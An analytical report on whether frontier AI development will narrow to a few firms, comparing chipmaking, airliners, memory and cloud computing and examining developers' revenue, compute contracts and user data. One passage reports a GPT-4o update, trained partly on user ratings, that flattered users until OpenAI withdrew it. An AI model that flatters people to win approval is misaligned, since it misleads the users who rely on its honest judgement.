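Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, is made in similar factories by several of the same companies, but its market has narrowed less. Samsung leads with 27.9%, and the five largest brands share about 86% of the market, according to UDN's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名*. One reason is that two of the five, Kioxia and SanDisk, share factories and split the cost of production while competing for customers.

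### Large airliners

In the mid-1970s, four companies outside the Soviet Union sold wide-body airliners: Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and Airbus. Developing a new airliner could by then bankrupt a company, as the 747 nearly did to Boeing in the late 1960s. By the 2000s, a new large airliner cost more than $10 billion to develop.

Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas made the mistake of launching very similar three-engined aircraft at almost the same time. Lockheed sold 250 of its TriStars, about half of what it needed to break even, and announced in 1981 that it would stop making them. McDonnell Douglas sold 446 of its DC-10s, then saved money by updating old designs while its rivals paid for new ones. It kept losing orders until Boeing bought it in 1997.

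The four firms narrowed to two in a little over twenty years, and those two have remained for almost thirty. Airbus delivered 793 airliners in 2025 and Boeing delivered 600. China's state-owned COMAC has sold a competing narrow-body aircraft, the C919, since 2023, but it has delivered only a few dozen, and the plane depends on Western engines.

### Why some industries kept a second firm

Experience lowers costs. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. By that rule, a single company that had built all 696 TriStars and DC-10s would have needed about 28% less labour for its last aircraft than Lockheed did for its last TriStar. Chipmakers learn in a similar way, because every wafer helps engineers find the causes of defects. TSMC makes chips for hundreds of customers, so it has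 more chances to learn than a company that makes only its own.

Experience helps the largest firm most when competitors can't copy what it has learned. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), each process in a chip factory takes substantial expertise, and combining them takes still more. Lithography is an extreme case, in which ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine and coordinates some 5,000 suppliers. Hacker reports that an ASML engineer told the founder of a Chinese competitor that he couldn't copy the machines even with the blueprints. Hacker also says Chinese companies have hired former ASML engineers without narrowing the gap. That may be out of date, because Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light, though it had not yet made working chips.

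Customers can keep a second supplier in business. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, it insisted on another source, and in 1982 Intel licensed its design to AMD, which is still Intel's main competitor in that market. Intel later tried something similar as a customer when it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV lithography. But that was less than the price of one EUV machine in 2010. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC put about $6 billion into ASML instead. That money could secure the machines, but Nikon had already stopped developing EUV, so there was no competing supplier left to fund.

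Buyers often pay too little to keep a second supplier in business because each would rather let the others pay. Suppose it costs $10 billion to keep a competitor going, and the competition saves buyers $20 billion. Buyers as a group gain, but a buyer with a tenth of the market saves only $2 billion and won't pay the $10 billion alone. Buyers may also prefer a discount now to competition later. In 1996 and 1997, American Airlines, Delta and Continental each agreed to buy only from Boeing for 20 years. The European Commission made Boeing give up that exclusivity before approving Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas.

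Governments have kept some competitors in business for longer than sales alone would have. France, Germany, Britain and Spain lent Airbus money to develop new aircraft, and Airbus had to repay the loans only if the aircraft sold. It probably wouldn't have survived its first decade without this help. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of the loans were illegal subsidies, and that Boeing had received illegal subsidies too. In South Korea, banks, some of them state-controlled, rescued the memory maker Hynix in the early 2000s. A few years earlier, the government had pressed Hynix's parent to merge with a rival. Hynix, now called SK hynix, is now the world's second-largest DRAM producer. Japan's government helped another DRAM maker, Elpida, in 2009, but the company failed three years later.

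The United States is now supporting three leading-edge chipmakers. It awarded Intel, TSMC and Samsung billions of dollars each for American factories, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel. One reason to fund several is that a customer can't easily move a design from one factory to another. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that one company's processors can't directly replace another's in a shortage. It recommended dividing the subsidies in proportion to American demand for each company's chips. The number of suppliers needed is a matter of opinion. Paolo Gargini, who long led the chip industry's technology roadmap, told Communications of the ACM after GlobalFoundries withdrew that "as long as you have two, it's sufficient; if you have three it's great".

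### Cloud computing and Intel

Heavy capital spending does not always reduce an industry to one or two firms. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, and cloud companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had about 29% of the world market, down from about a third, while Microsoft had 20% and Google 13%. In Britain, however, the competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of customers' spending.

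A cloud company can expand one data centre at a time, whereas a chipmaker must pay for an entire new process before it sells the first chip. Beyond a certain size, growth saves a cloud company less money, because another data centre costs it about as much as it would cost a somewhat smaller competitor. The market also grew fast enough for several companies to fill their data centres, and the three leaders could draw on profits from other businesses. Some companies still left, including Hewlett-Packard, which closed its public cloud in 2016, and most of those that remain are far smaller than the top three.

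A dominant manufacturer can also lose its lead while it still has plenty of money. Intel had the world's most advanced factories for decades and was a leading sponsor of EUV from 1992. But it tried to build its 10-nanometre node, planned for about 2016, with older lithography. ASML estimates that a comparable chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and nine with EUV, and each step can cause defects. Intel did not reach volume production until 2019, a year after TSMC introduced a similar node.

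Intel had also missed the smartphone chip market, so TSMC gained experience making iPhone chips while Intel depended mostly on PCs and servers. AMD then used TSMC's factories to take customers from Intel. Intel's half-hearted attempt to become a foundry in the 2010s had failed, as Bits&Chips' *The wars at the leading edge have begun* recounts.

ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a think-tank paper on chip manufacturing, concludes that competition restarts with each new process node, so the leader can fall behind. Intel's decline supports that, but only companies already close to the frontier could exploit it. Since then, the only new entrants at the leading edge have been heavily subsidised, and TSMC's share of foundry sales has kept growing.

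### Why these cases cannot give the odds

Examples of industries that narrowed show that it can happen, but not how often. If 100 industries had steeply rising costs, four good examples would be easy to find whether ten or ninety of them had narrowed. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to choose industries by their costs before looking at how many firms survived. Steel, cars and container shipping all need expensive assets, and each still has many large firms.

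The same bias affects explanations. Nikon and Canon led the lithography market in the mid-1990s and also had plenty of know-how, but ASML's know-how looks decisive because ASML won. The cases are better evidence of how an industry can narrow than of how likely this is in AI.

### How frontier AI compares

The entries below are judgements, and the firm counts for cloud computing and AI are less exact than the others.

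| Industry | Firms then and now | Speed of imitation | Life of assets | Scarce suppliers | Buyers' wish for alternatives | State support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | 25 (2002–03), 3 (2026) | Years | Decades, on older nodes | ASML | Strong, but moving means redesign | Heavy, in several countries |
| EUV machines | 4 (2000), 1 (2026) | Over a decade | Decades | Zeiss, for mirrors | Strong, but few buyers | Early US research; now China |
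| DRAM | About 20 (mid-1990s), 3 large ones (2026) | One to three years | Several years | Toolmakers | Strong and easy to act on | South Korea, Japan, China |
| Wide-body airliners | 4 (mid-1970s), 2 (2026) | A decade or more | Designs sell for decades | Engine makers | Strong, but mixed fleets cost more | Europe, United States, China |
| Cloud computing | 3 large ones and many small (2025) | Months to years | Buildings decades, chips years | Chip makers, electricity | Strong, but moving data is costly | Modest |
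| Frontier AI | About a dozen (2026) | Months | Models about a year, chips several years | TSMC, memory makers | Strong, and often easy to act on | Growing |

tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, argues that AI will narrow as chipmaking did if more compute keeps producing better models. The essay estimates that by 2028 a leading training run will need a data centre costing $152–304 billion, which would strain even Microsoft. The estimate assumes that the data centre pays for itself through training runs over four years. But a developer can rent a data centre, and the owner can lease it to someone else when a run ends. Foundries once did something similar for chip designers, who no longer had to own a factory. Nvidia became a giant that way, so narrowing in manufacturing actually made it easier to enter chip design.

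The biggest difference between AI and lithography is that AI is easier to imitate. Rivals caught up with GPT-4 in about a year, and they can learn a lot from a model's outputs, while a finished chip reveals little about how to build an EUV machine.

AI models also lose value unusually fast. Boeing still sells updated versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967, but a leading AI model may be obsolete within a year. Past spending therefore protects the leader less than it protects Boeing. But followers have to pay for new models just as often, and one bad year could force a poorer developer to drop out.

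Buyers of AI can change supplier more easily than buyers of airliners or advanced chips. tmychow looked at OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use models from many developers, and found that in early 2025 a typical model stayed among the five most used for only three weeks. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, however, and a large company that has built its work around one model may be slower to leave.

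The small number of hardware suppliers could help or hurt smaller AI developers. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and ASML makes the EUV machines used to produce them. As long as these suppliers sell to everyone, none of them gives one developer an exclusive advantage. But in a shortage, the richest developers can order years ahead and leave less for the others.

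State support matters most for competition between countries. ASML has no competitor in EUV, but the Dutch government has so far not allowed it to sell the machines to China. China has responded by funding domestic producers in all four industries: SMIC in advanced chips, CXMT in memory, COMAC in airliners and several projects in lithography. Their progress has been uneven. CXMT already competes for ordinary customers, but a Chinese EUV producer would have to replace ASML's thousands of specialised suppliers as well as ASML itself, according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. A government that treats AI as essential would probably keep funding an unprofitable national developer, even if its models were clearly worse than the leader's.

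## Revenue reinvested in computing power

ASML paid for its extreme-ultraviolet machines partly with profits from an earlier generation. An AI developer can similarly spend revenue on compute, use the compute to build a better model and serve more customers, and so earn more revenue to spend. People in the industry call this loop a flywheel. Investors can speed it up by paying now for compute that they expect future revenue to cover. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said he would rather have "the largest revenue than the largest data center", according to Fortune (2026).

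Several developers can grow at once by reinvesting revenue in computing power. This leads towards a single developer only if a small lead in computing power grows into a larger one.

### How strong the loop has to be

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The loop has three, and each can describe a leader's advantage over a follower:

- *a* is the extra capability the leader gets from each 1% of extra compute.
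- *b* is the extra revenue it wins, relative to the follower, from each 1% of extra capability.
- *c* is the extra compute it buys with each 1% of extra revenue.

After one pass through the loop, a 1% lead in compute becomes a lead of about *a* × *b* × *c* per cent. The lead grows if this product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The choice of capability scale doesn't affect the product, because a scale that doubles every percentage difference in capability doubles *a* and halves *b*.

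The numbers below are illustrative. The leader starts with 10% more compute than the follower.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Product | Lead after one round | Lead after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 15% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.3% |

In each of the last three rows, one link is a fifth as strong as in the first row, and the lead almost disappears whichever link is weakened. SpaceX seems to have a weak first link, since it has plenty of chips but its Grok models rank low. Chinese developers have a weak third link, since export controls stop them from buying the best chips however much they earn.

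If one round of the loop takes *T* years, the loop contributes ln(*a* × *b* × *c*) ÷ *T* to the own-feedback rate, φ. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. With a product of 1.5 and a round of 15 months, φ would be about 0.32 a year, so a catch-up rate of 0.5 would still close the gap. The lead would grow only if the product exceeded about 1.9. Because chips last several years, a lead in total compute would change more slowly than the table suggests.

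Extra chips can also raise a developer's revenue without improving its model if customers want more than its current chips can supply, as Anthropic says its customers do. This strengthens the loop until the developer has enough chips to serve everyone willing to pay.

### Run rates since 2023

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the company's revenue run rates for the previous three years. She said its computing capacity had grown about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 while its revenue had grown tenfold. These figures don't show how much of the revenue growth came from the extra compute. The investment firm InterCapital gives early figures for Anthropic, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* has the latest ones from the company's filings.

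| Date | OpenAI | Who gave the figure | Anthropic | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | Company | $0.09 billion (January 2024) | InterCapital |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | Company | $1 billion | Company |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company | $9 billion | Company |
| May 2026 | – | – | $47 billion | Fortune |
| End of July 2026 | – | – | $65 billion | Unnamed source |
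| Late September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources | – | – |
| End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Company | $71 billion | Company |
| End of October 2026 | – | – | $81 billion | Company |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | – | – |

The two September figures for OpenAI conflict. Axios reported the higher one, and Friar gave the lower one in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Friar's figure is more plausible, because OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That is an annual rate of about $40 billion. A growing company could well have reached a rate of $50 billion by the end of the quarter, but it is unlikely to have reached $70 billion.

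At the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue run rate was six times Anthropic's. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic's was about 60% higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI's sixfold advantage therefore did not lock in its lead through the cycle in which more revenue buys more compute, which produces better models and a still larger share of the market.

The reversal is good evidence that a large lead in revenue wasn't enough to keep a company in front, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop. A strong loop can also help a follower that finds a product customers want, as Anthropic did with its coding tool. The same loop could now be widening Anthropic's lead, though another reversal would make that less likely.

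### Whether better models bring in more revenue

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has observed a link between AI revenue and ECI scores, and the figures in this report show one too. The highest ECI score rose from 143 at the end of 2024 to 155 a year later and 169 in early November 2026. Over the same period, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $7 billion to $29 billion and then to about $131 billion. In both intervals, each additional ECI point corresponded to 11–13% more revenue.

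Two quantities that both grow quickly will look closely linked even if neither causes the other, and this comparison has only three dates. More importantly, the link fits the industry's total revenue much better than each company's share. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in each interval, while OpenAI's grew a little over threefold and then 2.5-fold. OpenAI held the ECI record from December 2025 until 9 June 2026, yet during those months Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to at least $47 billion.

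Customers may care about skills that a general index doesn't weight heavily, such as long coding tasks. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (via Hindustan Times). Yet GPT-6.2 Astra ranked in the top two on the ECI. So *b* may be large for the abilities customers pay for and small for the rest.

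Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has also been unstable. It rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because demand grew faster than the capacity Anthropic had already ordered. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. That implies about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, 75% more than in the second. Revenue rose by only 47%, so each dollar of compute brought in about $1.72. Some of the new compute went to research that could pay off later, so a single quarter may understate the return.

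Some of the revenue seems to come from competitors. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including developers that trained models on Claude's answers (distillation), according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That would be about $1.7–2.3 billion for the first nine months. Any sales used for distillation paid for Anthropic's compute but also helped its rivals catch up.

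### How outside money changes the loop

Suppose a leader has revenue of $20 billion and a follower has $5 billion, and each spends half of it on compute. The leader spends $10 billion and the follower $2.5 billion. If investors give the follower another $7.5 billion for compute, both spend the same amount, so the fourfold lead in revenue produces no lead in compute, and *c*, as defined above, is zero.

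Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising revenue instead of investors' money. If one of their models is weak, they lose AI customers but can still afford to train the next one. Even companies with other sources of revenue have limited resources, though. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX, which also has rocket and satellite businesses, has agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

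Investors can also make *c* larger than 1. If they think the company with the fastest-growing revenue will win, a company that doubles its revenue may be able to raise more than twice as much money, while one whose growth slows struggles to raise any. Something like this may be happening to OpenAI. It recently sought a smaller funding round at a lower valuation than it had planned. It still had trouble completing a $20 billion round, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But investors have not abandoned the company, which they still valued at $1.25 trillion.

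Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by the blogger Zvi. So far the money has probably helped mostly by convincing suppliers that Anthropic can honour contracts worth many times its current revenue.

### Share sales, losses and debt

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for a first public offering, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The banks presumably bought a further 15% under an option, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company, including employees' stock, at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows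 not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Investors quickly changed their minds about what the shares were worth. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, when US share indexes were at seven-month lows. The price later fell below $83, then recovered to 45% above that level by 3 December. New shareholders have little say in how Anthropic spends their money. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

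Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is mostly an accounting effect. Investors had bought notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase of about $94.3 billion as a loss, though it paid out no cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit despite the cost of short-term compute.

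OpenAI is losing far more, with an operating loss in the third quarter of $10.9 billion according to PYMNTS, or $13.5 billion according to Landymore. It had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover losses at the $10.9 billion rate for about three years. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027.

Both companies' computing bills will rise. OpenAI has about $750 billion of compute commitments through the end of the decade, and Anthropic has $451.6 billion through the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the annual commitments are about 3.5 times OpenAI's current run rate and 1.3 times Anthropic's. Anthropic had only $6.2 billion of debt on 30 September, but it may issue up to $42 billion in notes to the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so lenders already see some risk that it won't repay them.

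### Contracts signed before a shortage

The table lists Anthropic's largest disclosed compute contracts. The amounts come from its filings, as reported by Tom's Hardware, with a newer figure for Google from Rijo.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years after delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach |
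| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach or missed delivery |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site |

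When chips are scarce, developers that signed long-term contracts early have an advantage. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the difference were 50%, a developer with an old contract would get 50% more compute for the same money than a newcomer renting at short notice. If no spare chips exist, the newcomer may have to wait a year or more, however much revenue it has.

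Power can cause similar delays, because a new data centre may need a grid connection, a stronger network and more generating capacity. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its own data centres need. The Financial Times reported that it also agreed in September to commit $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not confirm the report, according to Observer. Developers that already have sites and connections can keep adding chips while others wait for theirs.

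The same contracts become a burden if demand falls. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but the company must pay most of its suppliers anyway. A rival that waited could then rent unwanted capacity cheaply, perhaps with newer chips. A long contract is therefore partly a bet on future revenue, and the early buyer gains if demand keeps growing.

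Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX too can cancel its contract with 90 days' notice. It could then use the chips to train Grok, but would lose about $3.1 billion a month in rent at full delivery. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has begun a programme, Anthropic Direct, to depend less on such suppliers, in which partners provide the site, power and day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the equipment.

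A shortage of computing power is more likely to protect a few large developers from new competitors than to leave only one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of capacity, and Google designs its own AI chips. A start-up with a better method but no contracts for capacity would find it much harder to turn its first revenue into a frontier model.

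## User data and the cost of switching

Customers give an AI developer data as well as revenue, and people use the term "data advantage" for two effects of that data. Customers' conversations may help the developer improve the model for everyone, which can attract new customers. Whatever customers have stored with the developer also makes switching to a rival harder, but that only helps it keep the customers it already has.

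### A model of learning from customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that have the same costs and compete on price in every period. To a customer, each firm's product is worth

s + f(N)

where s is its value without any customer data and N is the number of periods in which the firm has already sold. The function f measures how much the firm has learned from those sales, and it rises up to a maximum. All customers buy from whichever firm offers the better combination of quality and price.

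If a firm's learning benefits all its customers equally, the firm that wins one period also wins every later one, because its product improves while its rival's does not. But a firm with less data can still win the first period. Suppose the leader's product is worth 10 a year to each customer and can't improve further. A new rival's product is worth 8 in its first two years of sales and 11 after that, and both firms value each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's. The rival can sell at 2 below cost for two years, then at 1 above cost indefinitely. Its early losses are worth 3.8 per customer today and its later profits 8.1, so it takes the market. If the rival's product took five years to improve, the losses would be worth 8.2 and the profits 5.9, and the leader would keep its customers.

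The economic model has no fixed costs, so the rival never runs out of money while it learns. A real AI developer must also pay for research during those years, so a data lead is more useful against poorly funded rivals than against Google or Meta.

In a second version, what a firm learns from a customer improves the product only for that customer, as with a smart thermostat, so the product becomes harder to leave the longer someone uses it. The same firm wins as before, but it earns less. A customer who tries the losing firm's product lets that firm learn their preferences. This gives the customer a better alternative later, so the winner has to offer a lower price to keep them.

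A leader is safest when both kinds of learning happen together. Customers who expect to become tied to a product want the one that most other people will help to improve, so they may choose the leader simply because they expect others to. The same can happen when a product improves while people are still using it. But Hagiu and Wright say in *Data-enabled learning* that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, like those of a telephone system, and less likely to lock customers in.

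According to Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?*, data protects a leader only if more of it keeps adding value even at high volumes, it does not go out of date quickly, and rivals cannot buy a substitute or copy the resulting improvements. Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, soon faced strong competitors because a thermostat needs little data to learn a household's preferences. Dragon's speech-recognition software once had to learn each user's voice, but newer systems trained on existing databases need little or no practice with each user.

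Chatbots meet these conditions only in part. Like the newer speech software, they learn most of what they know before customers use them, and rivals can copy some improvements by distillation. User data may matter more for handling rare cases. Driver-assistance software may need only moderate use to reach 90% accuracy, but far more to reach the 99.99% that makes it safe, and an AI agent trusted with a company's accounts may be similar.

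### What click data is worth to a search engine

In its 2024 ruling against Google, a US court found that the company's exclusive contracts had denied rivals the search volume they needed to compete, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025). In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues measured how much that volume matters.

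Researchers followed 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for a year. As people began searching for these terms, they tracked how often users clicked the top result. Interest in a news story can fade for reasons unrelated to the search engine, so they counted only changes that came from Bing reordering its results. Each doubling of past searches raised the click rate by about half a percentage point. At that rate, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Two earlier studies found gains of similar size.

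Extra data keeps helping, but each further gain takes twice as much data as the last. Google has about eight times Bing's share of American desktop searches, which is only three doublings. Data is scarcest for unusual searches, which together make up a large share of the total. Over 38.7% of Bing's searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

Allcott and colleagues also ran an experiment with 2,354 internet users. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% moved to Bing. When they offered other Google users $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing after the payment ended. Many had apparently underrated Bing without having tried it.

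Another group accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days and received no reminder to switch back. Two months later, 46% were still using it. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or had not bothered. The researchers estimated that the direct cost of switching was less than a cent, but that about a third of users never think about which search engine they have.

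They then used these results to simulate several policies. The shares below allow for Bing's results improving as it gains data.

| Change | Google's share of US desktop search |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Google gives Bing its search and click data | 88.9% |
| Users of Google's Chrome browser must choose a search engine when they install it | 87.6% |
| All users are attentive and well informed | 75.7% |
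| Bing is the default at first, and users choose later | 74.2% |
| Bing is the permanent default | 50.0% |

Defaults and unfamiliarity thus appear to protect Google far more than its data does. The researchers call the data estimates speculative, partly because they extrapolate from new search terms to popular ones. It is also unclear how much users care about better results. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results, Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about nine points.

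### The order to share Google's data

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome but imposed other remedies, including a ban on exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google must also give certain rivals a one-time snapshot of its search data, which they may use to build search engines or AI products.

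The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires any company that receives Google's search data to protect it, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show each year that it still plans to compete. Judge Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily. He included AI companies to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

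However, Mehta did not find that Google's user data had made its AI answers better than its competitors', according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that a Google executive had publicly described the company's data as an advantage in training language models. The advantage may be real, but it has not been decisive. Since GPT-4, Google has had far more user data than OpenAI or Anthropic but has rarely had the top model.

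Rivals may wait a long time for the data. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the order during Google's appeal because any sharing was still months away, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December.

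The Knight-Georgetown Institute fears that the court narrowed the data so much that sharing it will achieve little. It notes that Google's index of web pages seems to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's. Allcott and colleagues did not estimate the index's value, so a new search company could gain more from it than their results on clicks suggest.

### From a conversation to a training example

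A developer needs permission to train on a conversation. OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking individual customers to allow training on their chats and coding sessions, with the setting on by default. It said it would keep data for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days otherwise. Both companies exclude business customers' data from training by default, so they cannot freely train on some of the most valuable work their models do.

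The developer then removes personal details, duplicates and spam. Most of what remains is of little use, because the model learns almost nothing from questions it already answers well. The developer can judge which answers were good from ratings or from indirect signs, such as whether the user asked the same question again. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those reactions, and uses the predictions as scores when training the main model with reinforcement learning.

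A coding agent's work log contains more information than a chat. It can record which files the agent read, which commands it ran, whether the software passed its tests and whether the programmer kept the changes. An AI developer with permission can also turn a failed job into an exercise for a new model by restoring the original files and letting the model try the job many times.

In September 2025, Cursor, the coding tool now called Grok Build, described how it used programmers' reactions to train its Tab model. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and at the time handled over 400 million requests a day. In the company's simplified account, the model earned 0.75 points when a programmer accepted a suggestion, lost 0.25 when they rejected it, and scored zero if it suggested nothing. Making a suggestion therefore raised its expected score only if the chance of acceptance was above 25%. Cursor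 could release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next round of training within two hours.

The company said the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before if the number of requests was the same. They had fewer bad suggestions to reject, which is useful but doesn't show that the model could write code it couldn't write before.

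Chai, which makes companion chatbots, reported larger gains in 2023. It trained a reward model to recognise replies that kept people talking, then tested it on groups of 10,000 new users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. These figures measure engagement, and the underlying model was small and already old.

User ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Test users had liked it, but it flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

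### Training that needs no users

The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* describes a concern that more complex models will need larger and more varied sets of human ratings, which would give a developer with many users a growing advantage. But a developer can also pay people to rate answers, as OpenAI did in 2022 for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It used about 40 contractors and tens of thousands of prompts, most from its early customers. People preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

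An AI model can also do the rating. In 2023 Google researchers trained two models to summarise text, one using human judgements and the other using a language model's. People preferred the first model's summaries 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time, over those of a model trained with neither. The difference between the two rates was not significant.

Ordinary software can check a model's answers in mathematics and much of programming. DeepSeek used such checks instead of human ratings to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. A company can generate almost unlimited numbers of these problems, so a trailing developer with few customers can train on them as much as its chips allow.

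Automatic checks work less well when success is a matter of judgement, as with a legal strategy or a presentation. Real use also reveals problems that nobody thought to include in an exercise. If an agent fails in a particular unusual way once in every 10,000 jobs, a developer whose agents do a million jobs a day will see that failure about 100 times a day, while one whose agents do 10,000 will see it about once. The larger developer's advantage should grow as agents take on longer and more varied work, provided customers let developers use the logs.

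So far, having many users has not kept any developer ahead. Models from both Anthropic and Google have at times overtaken OpenAI's, even though ChatGPT has been the most popular chatbot since its release in 2022.

### Why customers stay and why they leave

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations to remember their job, family and preferred style. Hagiu and Wright's model includes this kind of learning about individual users, which makes a new assistant seem worse at first. But much of what an assistant remembers fits on a few pages of text. When Anthropic gave paying individual users a memory feature in October 2025, it also let them import memories from other chatbots and export their memories from Claude.

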